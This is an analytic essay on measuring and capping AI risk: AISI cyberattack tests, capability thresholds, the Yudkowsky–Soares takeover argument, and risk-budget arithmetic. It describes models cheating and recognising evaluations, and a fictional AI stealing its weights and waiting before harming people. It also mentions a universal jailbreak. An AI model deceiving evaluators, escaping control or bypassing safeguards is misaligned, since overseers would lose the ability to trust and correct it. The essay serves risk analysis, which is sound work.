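In one AISI test, a model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version saved later in development finished it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can also complete it.

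Steady improvement could produce this pattern, as some simple arithmetic (not AISI's) shows. If each step has the same chance of success, p, and an attempt ends at the first failure, the chance of finishing all 32 steps is p³².

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
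| 99% | 27 | 72% |

When the model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, it still almost never finishes. A smaller improvement, from 90% to 98%, takes it from finishing one attempt in thirty to finishing half of them. A count of completed attacks would therefore show almost none and then a sharp rise, even though a count of completed steps would show steady progress throughout.

The rise is sharper if an attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. The average number of steps is therefore a better early warning than the number of completed attacks, and AISI was right to record it.

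In real attacks, some steps are far harder than others, so a model may stay stuck at one for months and then pass several at once. A partial attack can also do harm, for instance by exposing passwords, and a company that notices an intruder at step 16 can shut the intruder out. The samples are also small. If Mythos Preview and the later checkpoint had the same underlying success rate, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 out of 10 would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

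### Predicting which abilities come next

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Perplexity is based on the same error in predicting unseen text that scaling laws track, so lower is better. Perplexity tests don't go out of date the way benchmarks do, and OpenAI has used the measure since its early models.

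GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own material, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI reports that models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the figure fell below 0.8. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems the company had been giving them at about 0.76. OpenAI expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

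Even with a smooth measure of capability, nobody can yet tell in advance at what level systems become dangerous. Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular abilities would appear at particular levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, goes further, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) includes Yudkowsky's remark and adds two objections. The first is that perplexity covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, despite nearly three years of improvements in post-training between them. The second is that developers split text into pieces differently and test on different material, so a score of 0.76 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.76 at another. Pachocki acknowledges most of this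 in his post, and also that the lowest achievable value is unknown.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a capability level they won't pass until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and then to set a new one. This ceiling on the running maximum would rise as safety research advances. It could be a sensible rule, but it doesn't imply that the world can safely make only a fixed amount of progress.

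### The thresholds developers have set

Leading companies already attach duties to levels of capability. In documents called safety frameworks, they describe abilities they consider dangerous and commit to precautions once a model has them. They define these capability thresholds by what a model could help someone do, not by its ECI score.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and designated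 GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in September.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not reached CB-2, although it said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

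These thresholds are ceilings too, and two models rated High don't add up to one rated Critical. Their wording also leaves a lot to judgement, since no test result determines when help becomes "significant".

The companies set the thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them. Outside evaluators such as AISI and METR can advise, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the companies control the evaluators' access. This makes it hard for outsiders to settle disagreements about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own policy sets for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's work but finds it hard to say by how much. Most of the evidence that might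 settle the question is redacted.

Capability thresholds also leave out who can use a model. Transformer observes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar hacking abilities, but Anthropic withheld its model while OpenAI released a version to the public that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round those refusals on any topic. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. The danger from GPT-5.5 therefore depended on how well its safeguards worked as well as on its hacking ability, and capability scores don't measure safeguards.

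The harm a model can do depends as much on defences as on access. A model that can find flaws in software is most dangerous on the day it appears. If defenders use it to find and repair those flaws first, an equally capable model does less harm a year later. Defences help less in biology, because a company can repair a program overnight, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes many months. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the planet by the same amount however well the world has prepared.

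## What if the danger comes from one system crossing a threshold?

Some researchers think a single AI system with enough ability and the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe on its own, without any build-up. If they are right, the number of weaker systems that came before it does not directly affect the danger.

### The argument that one system is enough

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence would outdo every person at almost every mental task. They don't think any existing system is that dangerous.

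*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and summarizes its argument. According to the book, companies will eventually build superintelligence because they are trying to, they expect to profit from it, and nothing in physics rules it out. They will not understand it, because nobody can tell what a trained model will do by looking at its billions of numbers. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, much as a chess program protects its queen because that helps it win.

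Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that developers can't reliably choose those goals. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people ended up craving ice cream and crisps. Training might likewise produce a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what its developers wanted. A misaligned superintelligence would have little reason to keep people around, and it would win any conflict with them because it could think thousands of times faster, copy itself in minutes and use strategies nobody anticipated.

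In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeoff so fast that no institution has time to react, which gives one system a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and resources that nobody can overturn. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's arguments for such a fast takeoff are circular. *The Problem*, an essay that shares his worry, offers some evidence from history. In board games and protein structure prediction, AI systems spent little or no time at the level of the best professionals before far surpassing them. But those are narrow tasks with clear scores, and METR's results suggest that models improve less evenly on work that calls for judgement.

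All of these steps depend on one system's capabilities and goals, not on how much AI the world has already built, so a limit on the total would target the wrong thing.

### Would gradual progress give a warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish systems weak enough to study safely from the first system powerful enough to be a point of no return. Kraus objects that they never explain why the division should be so sharp. Perhaps they expect machine intelligence to jump at some point, as human intelligence far surpassed that of chimpanzees once human brains had grown several times larger. If abilities grow steadily instead, developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

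Kraus also finds the book's central story implausible. In it, an AI system called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Yet its developer does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. Kraus thinks job losses, scams and perhaps attacks with biological weapons would have alarmed the public well before then.

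*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* says the philosopher Will MacAskill has also argued from gradual progress, and replies that steady growth in an AI's underlying intelligence doesn't imply steady growth in what it can accomplish. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement. Each neutron in a chain reaction releases others. If 1,000 neutrons each produce 0.99 new ones on average, fewer than one is left after 1,000 rounds. If they each produce 1.01, there are about 21 million. In the simulated 32-step cyberattack, small gains at each step similarly lead to a sharp rise in completed attacks.

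The comparison to a chain reaction shows that smooth progress can have sudden results, but not that AI has a threshold or where it would be. AI researchers have no equivalent of the calculation physicists use to predict when a chain reaction will sustain itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a reply that doesn't depend on suddenness. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement, says that an AI that people would survive testing, even if the test failed, is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says that people can learn from some failures while others kill the observers, and that safety methods have to work in both cases even if progress from one to the other is gradual.

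The logic is right, since nobody can rehearse a fatal failure. How much it should worry people depends on how different the two situations are. If the next system is only slightly more capable than the last, the same methods are more likely to work on it. But a system that has just become able to overpower its developers may also have new reasons to deceive them.

Much then depends on whether there is a "warning shot", an incident that falls short of catastrophe but persuades people to act. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons to expect one. AI abilities are uneven, so a system might attempt something harmful before it is good enough to succeed, and if progress stalled for a while, such failures would have more time to occur. Smaller incidents have already influenced the debate. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity "isn't great at responding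 to shocks" and that a disaster would probably help only if people were already worried about superintelligence. Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger and observes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harm from current systems is much smaller than the harm they are asked to imagine.

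### A threshold that defences can move

A superintelligence could want to take over and still fail. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, succeeds by overcoming a series of obstacles, and Kraus points out that people could make many of them harder to overcome. AI companies could protect their models' weights from theft, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap models could read everything a more capable system writes and flag signs of malice. Billions of other capable AI agents might also exist by then, and some could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if nobody can steer any of these agents, they might cooperate with one another and leave people out.

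Slow adoption could also keep a capable system from gaining influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* attributes much of the delay to safety concerns in fields where mistakes endanger people. It describes a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The example supports caution about deployment and shows that good results in a developer's tests may not carry over to real use.

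If defences matter, the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous varies with circumstances. Better security raises it, and giving AI systems more access to money, laboratories or power grids lowers it. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "the AI (or the AI ecosystem)" that has to be safe, so the threshold might also depend on several systems acting together. Starting with a fixed threshold makes it easier to see how these complications affect a limit.

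### A fixed threshold in an unknown place

In the 1990s the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied this problem for natural resources. Suppose a town pumps fresh water from under the coast. If the water falls below some unknown level, seawater flows in and ruins the supply. If the water once fell to 20 metres without trouble, the town can let it fall that far again. It takes a new risk only when it pumps the water lower than ever before.

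For AI, the equivalent is the running maximum of capability. Let m be the highest level any system has reached so far and x a higher level that developers are considering. F(x) is the probability, judged at the start, that the threshold lies at or below x. If every level up to m has proved safe, then:

risk of going from m to x = (F(x) − F(m)) ÷ (1 − F(m))

The numerator is the chance that the threshold lies between the two levels. The denominator excludes the possibilities that experience has already ruled out. If x is no higher than m, the risk is zero.

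Take an invented example in which the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 points of a capability index, and the frontier rises by 15 points a year. The probability F(x) is then x ÷ 100. (Points on real indices don't correspond to known amounts of danger.)

| Year | Frontier at the end of the year | Risk that year, if earlier years were safe | Total risk since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
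| 1 | 15 | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 30 | 15 ÷ 85 = 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 15 ÷ 70 = 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 60 | 15 ÷ 55 = 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 75 | 15 ÷ 40 = 38% | 75% |
| 6 | 90 | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% | 90% |

Even if progress is steady, the yearly risk rises, because each safe year leaves fewer places where the threshold could be. Reaching 30 points carries a total risk of 30% whether developers get there in one jump, in two years or in thirty, because they cross the same 30 points.

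This looks rather like a carbon budget. Speed makes no difference, and a government willing to accept a 30% risk could allow exactly 30 points of progress. But developers would not use up those points by building more systems. Once someone had reached 15 points safely, a thousand other companies could build systems at 15 and add nothing to the risk. (If each new system had its own chance of going wrong, they would add some.)

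Past progress also differs from past emissions, which permanently reduce the remaining budget. If the first 30 points turn out to be safe, the 30% risk of reaching them has passed, and whether to go further depends only on the risk ahead. A government deciding afresh at that point might allow more progress or none.

The rise in yearly risk depends partly on assuming that a threshold definitely lies within the 100 points. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of a threshold, equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The first year's risk is then 7.5%. After 50 safe points, the chance that a threshold lies ahead has fallen from 50% to 33%, because safe progress is evidence that there may be no threshold. The risk from the next point has still risen, from 0.5% to about 0.67%.

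### Why speed can still matter

Speed drops out of this calculation only because the threshold doesn't move. Now let safety research and better defences raise it by 5 points a year. Developers are then in danger only to the extent that they outrun these improvements:

risk of reaching x = (x − 5 × years taken) ÷ 100

| Frontier's yearly rise | Years to reach 30 points | Rise in the threshold by then | Total risk |
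|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 1 | 5 points | 25% |
| 15 points | 2 | 10 points | 20% |
| 7.5 points | 4 | 20 points | 10% |
| 5 points | 6 | 30 points | 0% |

Halving the speed from 15 points a year to 7.5 halves the risk, and at 5 points a year the frontier never catches up with the threshold. This is the clearest case for slowing down, but it assumes that safety improves with time. If safety improves only as AI does, for instance because researchers need capable models to study or to help with the work, slowing AI progress also slows safety progress. If the threshold rises one point for every three points of AI progress, reaching 30 carries a 20% risk at every speed.

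Kraus thinks near-future systems may contribute useful ideas to alignment research while still being safe to use. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. The value of a slower pace therefore depends partly on how much of the safety work people can do without more advanced AI.

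The threshold can also fall. Suppose developers stop at 30 points, which has proved safe, but the threshold drops by 5 points a year because society keeps giving AI systems more access. The risk over the next year is 5 in 70, or about 7%, even though no system has improved. A ceiling on capability would need to come down to keep people safe, but a company can't easily withdraw an open model that others have already downloaded.

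A slower pace gives people more time to notice trouble between steps. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside evaluators sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model before release, and that they often have to share a single connection to it and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models also cheat more and are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them, so their behaviour in a test may not show how they would act elsewhere. More time would help with the usage limits, but it wouldn't by itself stop a model from behaving well only when it detects a test.

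### When harm arrives late

The inference that past levels were safe holds only if crossing the threshold causes visible harm straight away. In the book's story, Sable steals its own weights and secretly runs a copy before it does anything that people can't ignore. A misaligned system might wait years for better access or more copies of itself.

Suppose harm always appears two years after a system crosses the threshold. With the frontier rising 15 points a year, developers reach 60 points after four years without harm. They then know only that levels up to 30 were safe, because that was the frontier two years earlier. The chance that they have already crossed the threshold without knowing it is 30 in 70, or 43%. If they had reached 60 points at 5 points a year, only the last 10 points would still be in doubt, and the chance would be 10 in 50, or 20%.

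Reaching 60 points carries a 60% risk at either speed. Speed changes how much of that risk is still unresolved when people decide whether to go on. If developers stopped at 60, they would still face the unresolved part, like a large zero emissions commitment, and nobody knows how long the delay would be.

A delay of uncertain length is worse, because quiet years then never settle the question completely. Let p be the chance that a step crossed the threshold and h the yearly chance of catastrophe if it did. After n quiet years:

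chance the step crossed it = p × (1 − h)ⁿ ÷ (p × (1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and h is 10%, five quiet years lower the chance only to 20%, and ten lower it to 13%. A government that treated the first quiet year as proof of safety would be much too confident.

Tankov (2025) models the climate version of this problem, in which nobody knows how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before it reaches a tipping point, and measurements don't reliably show whether it has reached one. Tankov assumes that people are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point but dislike the physical risks that follow it. The best policy in the model alternates between strong and weak as the perceived risk changes. An AI policy based on unclear warning signs might likewise pause development after each alarm and allow it to speed up once the alarm faded.

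### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps explain when speed matters. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent exposed to it. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the development of superintelligence. Crossing the unknown fixed threshold is a pure step risk, because staying at the current frontier is safe for any length of time.

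Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out how the pace of technology affects each sort. They start from the hazard rate δ, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. Adding it up over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and then:

chance that civilisation survives = e^(−X)

Let A be the level of technology and v the speed at which it rises. (They write v as A with a dot above it.) For a state risk, the hazard rate depends only on A, and the time spent at each level is proportional to 1 ÷ v. So:

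state risk added per unit of progress = δ(A) ÷ v

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the risk of passing through any stretch of it. Stopping permanently at a level that carries any yearly risk makes catastrophe eventually certain, because even a small yearly risk adds up without limit. In one example, suddenly skipping ten years in which the yearly risk starts at 0.1% raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%.

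For a step risk, which they call a transition risk, the danger comes from developing new technology. The 2025 slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* put this in a general form. Leaving out the effect of safety policy, it is:

hazard rate = v^ζ × f(A)

step risk added per unit of progress = v^(ζ − 1) × f(A)

Here f(A) describes how dangerous new developments are at level A, and the exponent ζ (zeta) determines whether developments are more dangerous when they happen close together.

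| Value of ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on the total risk of a given advance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by 29% |
| 1 | no change |
| 1.5 | rises by 41% |
| 2 | doubles |

The fixed threshold corresponds to a ζ of exactly 1. In the 100-point example, f(A) is 1 ÷ (100 − A), and adding this up over the first 30 points gives X = ln(100 ÷ 70), or about 0.36. The chance of survival is e^(−0.36), or 70%, as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in his models of technological and AI risk, in which each new development is like a turn at Russian roulette.

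When both sorts of risk are present, an intermediate speed may be safest. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a later version of the paper as saying that faster growth raises transition risk if ζ is effectively above 1, and that the safest growth rate can then be finite but stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state risk is 1% a year, ζ is 2 and f(A) is 0.0004 throughout. Advancing 30 points then carries a total risk of about 27% at 1 point a year, 11% at 5 points and 18% at 15 points.

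The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high, partly because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. This result concerns speeding up all technology together, so it doesn't necessarily argue against slowing AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that helping vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may lower risk more than changing the pace of both.

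They also give an example in which safety measures improve only with time. If technology accelerates enough to outrun those measures, the chance of survival drops to zero. The same mechanism operates in the example of the threshold that rises 5 points a year. Their optimistic results for policy assume that governments balance safety against consumption well, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure to do so could reverse the conclusion.

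Whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile then depends on how the step risk compares with the risks of waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural catastrophes is below one in 870,000. The risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics are harder to estimate and probably much higher. If these risks together came to 0.1% a year, waiting ten years would carry a risk of about 1%, so the delay would reduce total risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than one percentage point. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that a superintelligence which turned out well could reduce most other risks, so delay could raise total risk if the danger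 from AI were small.

Bostrom has since examined how long a pause should last. His analysis gives weight to people who would die waiting for technology that might have saved them, which a calculation based only on humanity's survival leaves out. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that the best pause is shorter if death rates rise during it, for instance because of biological weapons made with AI, and longer if advances against ageing lower them. Bostrom emphasises that the results don't translate directly into policy.

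### A ceiling, or a decision about each step

If people knew where the threshold was, they could set a ceiling below it. They would need to leave a margin for errors in measuring capability and move the ceiling whenever defences improved or weakened. Countries would not have to divide up a remaining amount, as they would with a carbon budget, because any number of them can stay under the same ceiling.

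An unknown threshold gives no such number. Any ceiling above the current frontier carries some risk, and the model can't say how much is acceptable. People have to decide whether each further step is worth its risk. Let q be the risk of the step, G what they gain if it is safe and L what they lose if it is not. Taking the step is better than stopping for good if:

G ÷ L > q ÷ (1 − q)

In the 100-point example, the first 15 points are worth the risk only if the gain is more than 18% of the loss. For the next 15, the gain must be more than 21% of the loss, and for the sixth step, from 75 to 90, more than 150%. If the loss is the death of everyone alive and the absence of all future generations, even a small q may be too high. Yudkowsky and Soares think q is close to 1 for superintelligence, so they want governments to stop all work that could lead to it.

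Economists have studied a similar sequence of decisions for possible climate tipping points. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models how policy affects both the chance of crossing a tipping point and what people know about where it lies. In its simulations, possible tipping points raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. In *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the policymaker narrows down the threshold's location by observing how the climate responds in each period. In this model, possible tipping points lower peak warming under the best policy by up to 0.5 °C.

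Peak temperature is a running maximum, like frontier AI capability. But once a government has chosen a peak temperature, it can use the TCRE to convert that limit into an approximate number of tonnes, so it can set a carbon budget even without knowing where the dangerous threshold is. A government that chose a maximum level of AI capability would have a ceiling but no cumulative quantity to convert it into.

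Stopping now can also be temporary. If a year of research would lower the risk of the next 15 points from 15% to 10%, and the gain would be almost as large a year later, waiting is better than going ahead today, even for someone who thinks a 15% risk is worth taking.

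## Can risk itself be budgeted?

Training compute, the amount of AI in use and frontier capability are all unreliable measures of risk, so a government might try to budget the risk itself. A risk budget is a maximum total probability of catastrophe, divided among activities or years. It requires an estimate of each activity's risk, but not proof that a FLOP or a point on a capability index always carries the same risk.

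In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity set a "strict risk budget over our entire future" and treat it as a non-renewable resource. The budget is for existential risks, which could destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, or through a collapse or tyranny from which people never recover. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes the book at length and includes Ord's arithmetic.

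If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. A constant risk, like constant emissions, eventually uses up any finite budget. But if people cut the risk by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the percentages would never add up to more than 10%, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The forum post adds that a constant risk could also stay within a budget if it were tiny and the future had an end. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year would total about 1% over a trillion years.

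Ord thinks the present risk is far higher. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) reports that he estimates the risk over the next century at one in ten from AI and about one in six from all causes. On those estimates, AI alone would use up a 10% budget for the entire future within a hundred years.

### Ten chances of 1%

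Suppose people carry out n activities, each with the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the activities don't affect one another. The chance that all of them turn out safely is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, ten activities carry a total risk of 9.6%, and an eleventh raises it to 10.5%. A budget of 10% therefore allows ten. A hundred activities carry a risk of 63%. Adding their individual risks would give 100%, but that sum counts cases in which two or more activities go wrong more than once.

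The number of activities is a cumulative quantity here. Every activity adds to the total and nobody can undo it. Ten developers taking one chance each are as dangerous as one developer taking ten, whether they do it in a year or over a century. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the budget, where ln is the natural logarithm:

number of activities = ln(1 − budget) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With a 10% budget and p at 1%, the answer is 10.5. Climate scientists do much the same calculation when they divide the allowed warming by the TCRE. Of the AI quantities considered so far, this one is the closest to a carbon budget.

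As with progress towards an unknown threshold, though, activities that turn out safely leave no risk behind, so after ten of them people could reasonably allow themselves another 10% risk. If ten generations in a row did this, each would keep to its own budget, but the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period would be 65%. Ord's budget is non-renewable only if later generations agree to keep counting from the same date.

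### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Once people draw a ball, they can't put it back.

His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at acting together. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it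 is false.

The formula fits an urn in which each ball has its own 1% chance of being black. Drawing 100 balls then gives a 63% chance of at least one black ball. If instead exactly one of the urn's 100 balls is black, ten draws carry a 10% risk of disaster and 100 draws make it certain. This second urn is like the threshold at an unknown level of capability, and it is closer to what Bostrom has in mind. If there is a black ball and people never stop drawing, a budget only affects how soon they draw it.

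The number of people who can use an invention matters as well. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Disaster could then follow without any further discovery, because somebody would eventually want to destroy a city. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a city in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be 63%.

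An open AI model that could do comparable damage would create the same problem. The risk would grow with every person who downloaded the model, even if frontier capability never rose again. A risk budget could account for this growth, unlike a ceiling on frontier capability.

### Chances that are linked or changing

The risks from different activities often share causes. Ten companies may train their models by the same method, and a hidden flaw in that method may decide the outcome for all of them. If either all ten fail or none do, the total risk is 1% instead of 9.6%. A single failure is already the catastrophe here, unlike in the earlier example of 1,000 copies of a model, so correlated failures use up less of the budget than independent ones.

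A regulator who doesn't know how the activities are related can add the individual chances, since the total risk can't be higher than their sum. But each figure has to include the harm an activity would do in combination with others. If two AI systems are dangerous only together, testing each one alone will give a figure of zero for both.

The value of p also changes as models and safeguards improve. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles with each generation of models. The total risk is 6.2% after six generations and 12.2% after seven. If better safeguards instead halved the risk each time, starting at 1%, the total would stay below 2% however many generations developers released. A budget of 10% might therefore allow six generations or an unlimited number, depending on how p changes.

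Surviving one attempt is also evidence about the risk of the next. Suppose there is an even chance that every attempt carries a 2% risk and an even chance that none carries any. The first attempt still has a 1% risk, but the risk across a hundred attempts is 43% instead of 63%. If all hundred are safe, the chance that attempts carry any risk falls from 50% to 12%, and the risk of the next attempt falls to 0.23%.

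Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that statistics can't settle whether the urn contains a black ball until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. Past attempts can still change our estimate of the odds, but only if the next attempt resembles them, so a hundred safe models at today's level of capability are weak evidence about a much more capable one.

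### Sharing out the budget

Some writers want to divide a risk budget the way governments divide carbon allowances. *Risk Contracts*, a forum post described in its subtitle as "a crackpot idea", proposes contracts for global risks that people could trade like carbon dioxide permits.

The most detailed comparison is *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of the Delegation Risk Framework, a website about the risks of handing tasks to AI. Society would first decide how much AI risk to accept in total. It would then give shares to sectors such as healthcare and finance, which would divide them among organisations, and the organisations among their systems. Organisations with good safety practices could sell any of their share they didn't need. As with carbon, there would be disputes over how to divide the shares, since basing them on current use would favour the companies that are already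 biggest, and giving every system an equal share wouldn't account for differences in what the systems can do.

According to the site's *About This Site* page, Ozzie Gooen wrote the material in a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The page warns that experts haven't reviewed most of it and that some details may be invented. The warning is fair, since *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, on the same site, attributes to nuclear safety a target measured per flight-hour, which is an aviation unit. The site is a useful source of ideas, but it isn't evidence that they work.

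Gooen's budget measures expected damage rather than the chance of catastrophe. The site's *Introduction* defines delegation risk as the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its damage. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion both come to $10,000. If organisations could trade the first risk for the second, the total would stay the same but the chance of the worst outcome would rise. Human extinction has no agreed damage figure to include in the sum. Gooen's suggested cap is also monthly, so the allowance renews.

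He acknowledges the biggest problem. Sensors can measure carbon dioxide, but estimating AI risk takes scenarios and expert judgement.

### A judgement in place of a measurement

Scientists can check the TCRE against temperature records, and although they are still uncertain about it, they are not out by factors of ten or a hundred. An error of that size in p would change the budget almost in proportion:

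| Chance of catastrophe per activity | Activities a 10% budget allows | Total risk of a hundred activities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,053 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 63% |
| 10% | 1 | over 99.99% |

Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten over a century, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a single superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. These estimates concern different events, but neither is based on how often such events have happened.

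Developers can't safely build that record by trial and error. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, they would need about 300 attempts without a catastrophe. If p were actually 1%, that many attempts would have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer may accept, and describes several advantages of such limits. The same limit on expected deaths can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds for each may permit very different amounts of risk. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

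But they consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release, so that no single assessor determines the result. This makes manipulation harder but doesn't remove honest error. If five experts each underestimate the chance of success at their stage by half, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

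They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on capability tests.

### What a nuclear risk limit depends on

Other industries do use numerical limits. A nuclear plant in the UK is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, according to Koessler and colleagues. A chance below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

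Such a limit has a clear scope because a plant stays in one place and does one job, and the regulator can specify the harm, the period and the people at risk. Under US rules, the regulator considers individuals within one mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles.

Engineers can also estimate the chance of a rare accident without waiting for one. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause the accident, and calculate its probability from the known failure rates of the parts. If a plant's cooling pump and its backup each fail one time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But a flood could disable both pumps, which would make that figure far too low, so engineers also have to look for shared causes. An inspector can check the pumps, and a regulator can refuse to let the plant run.

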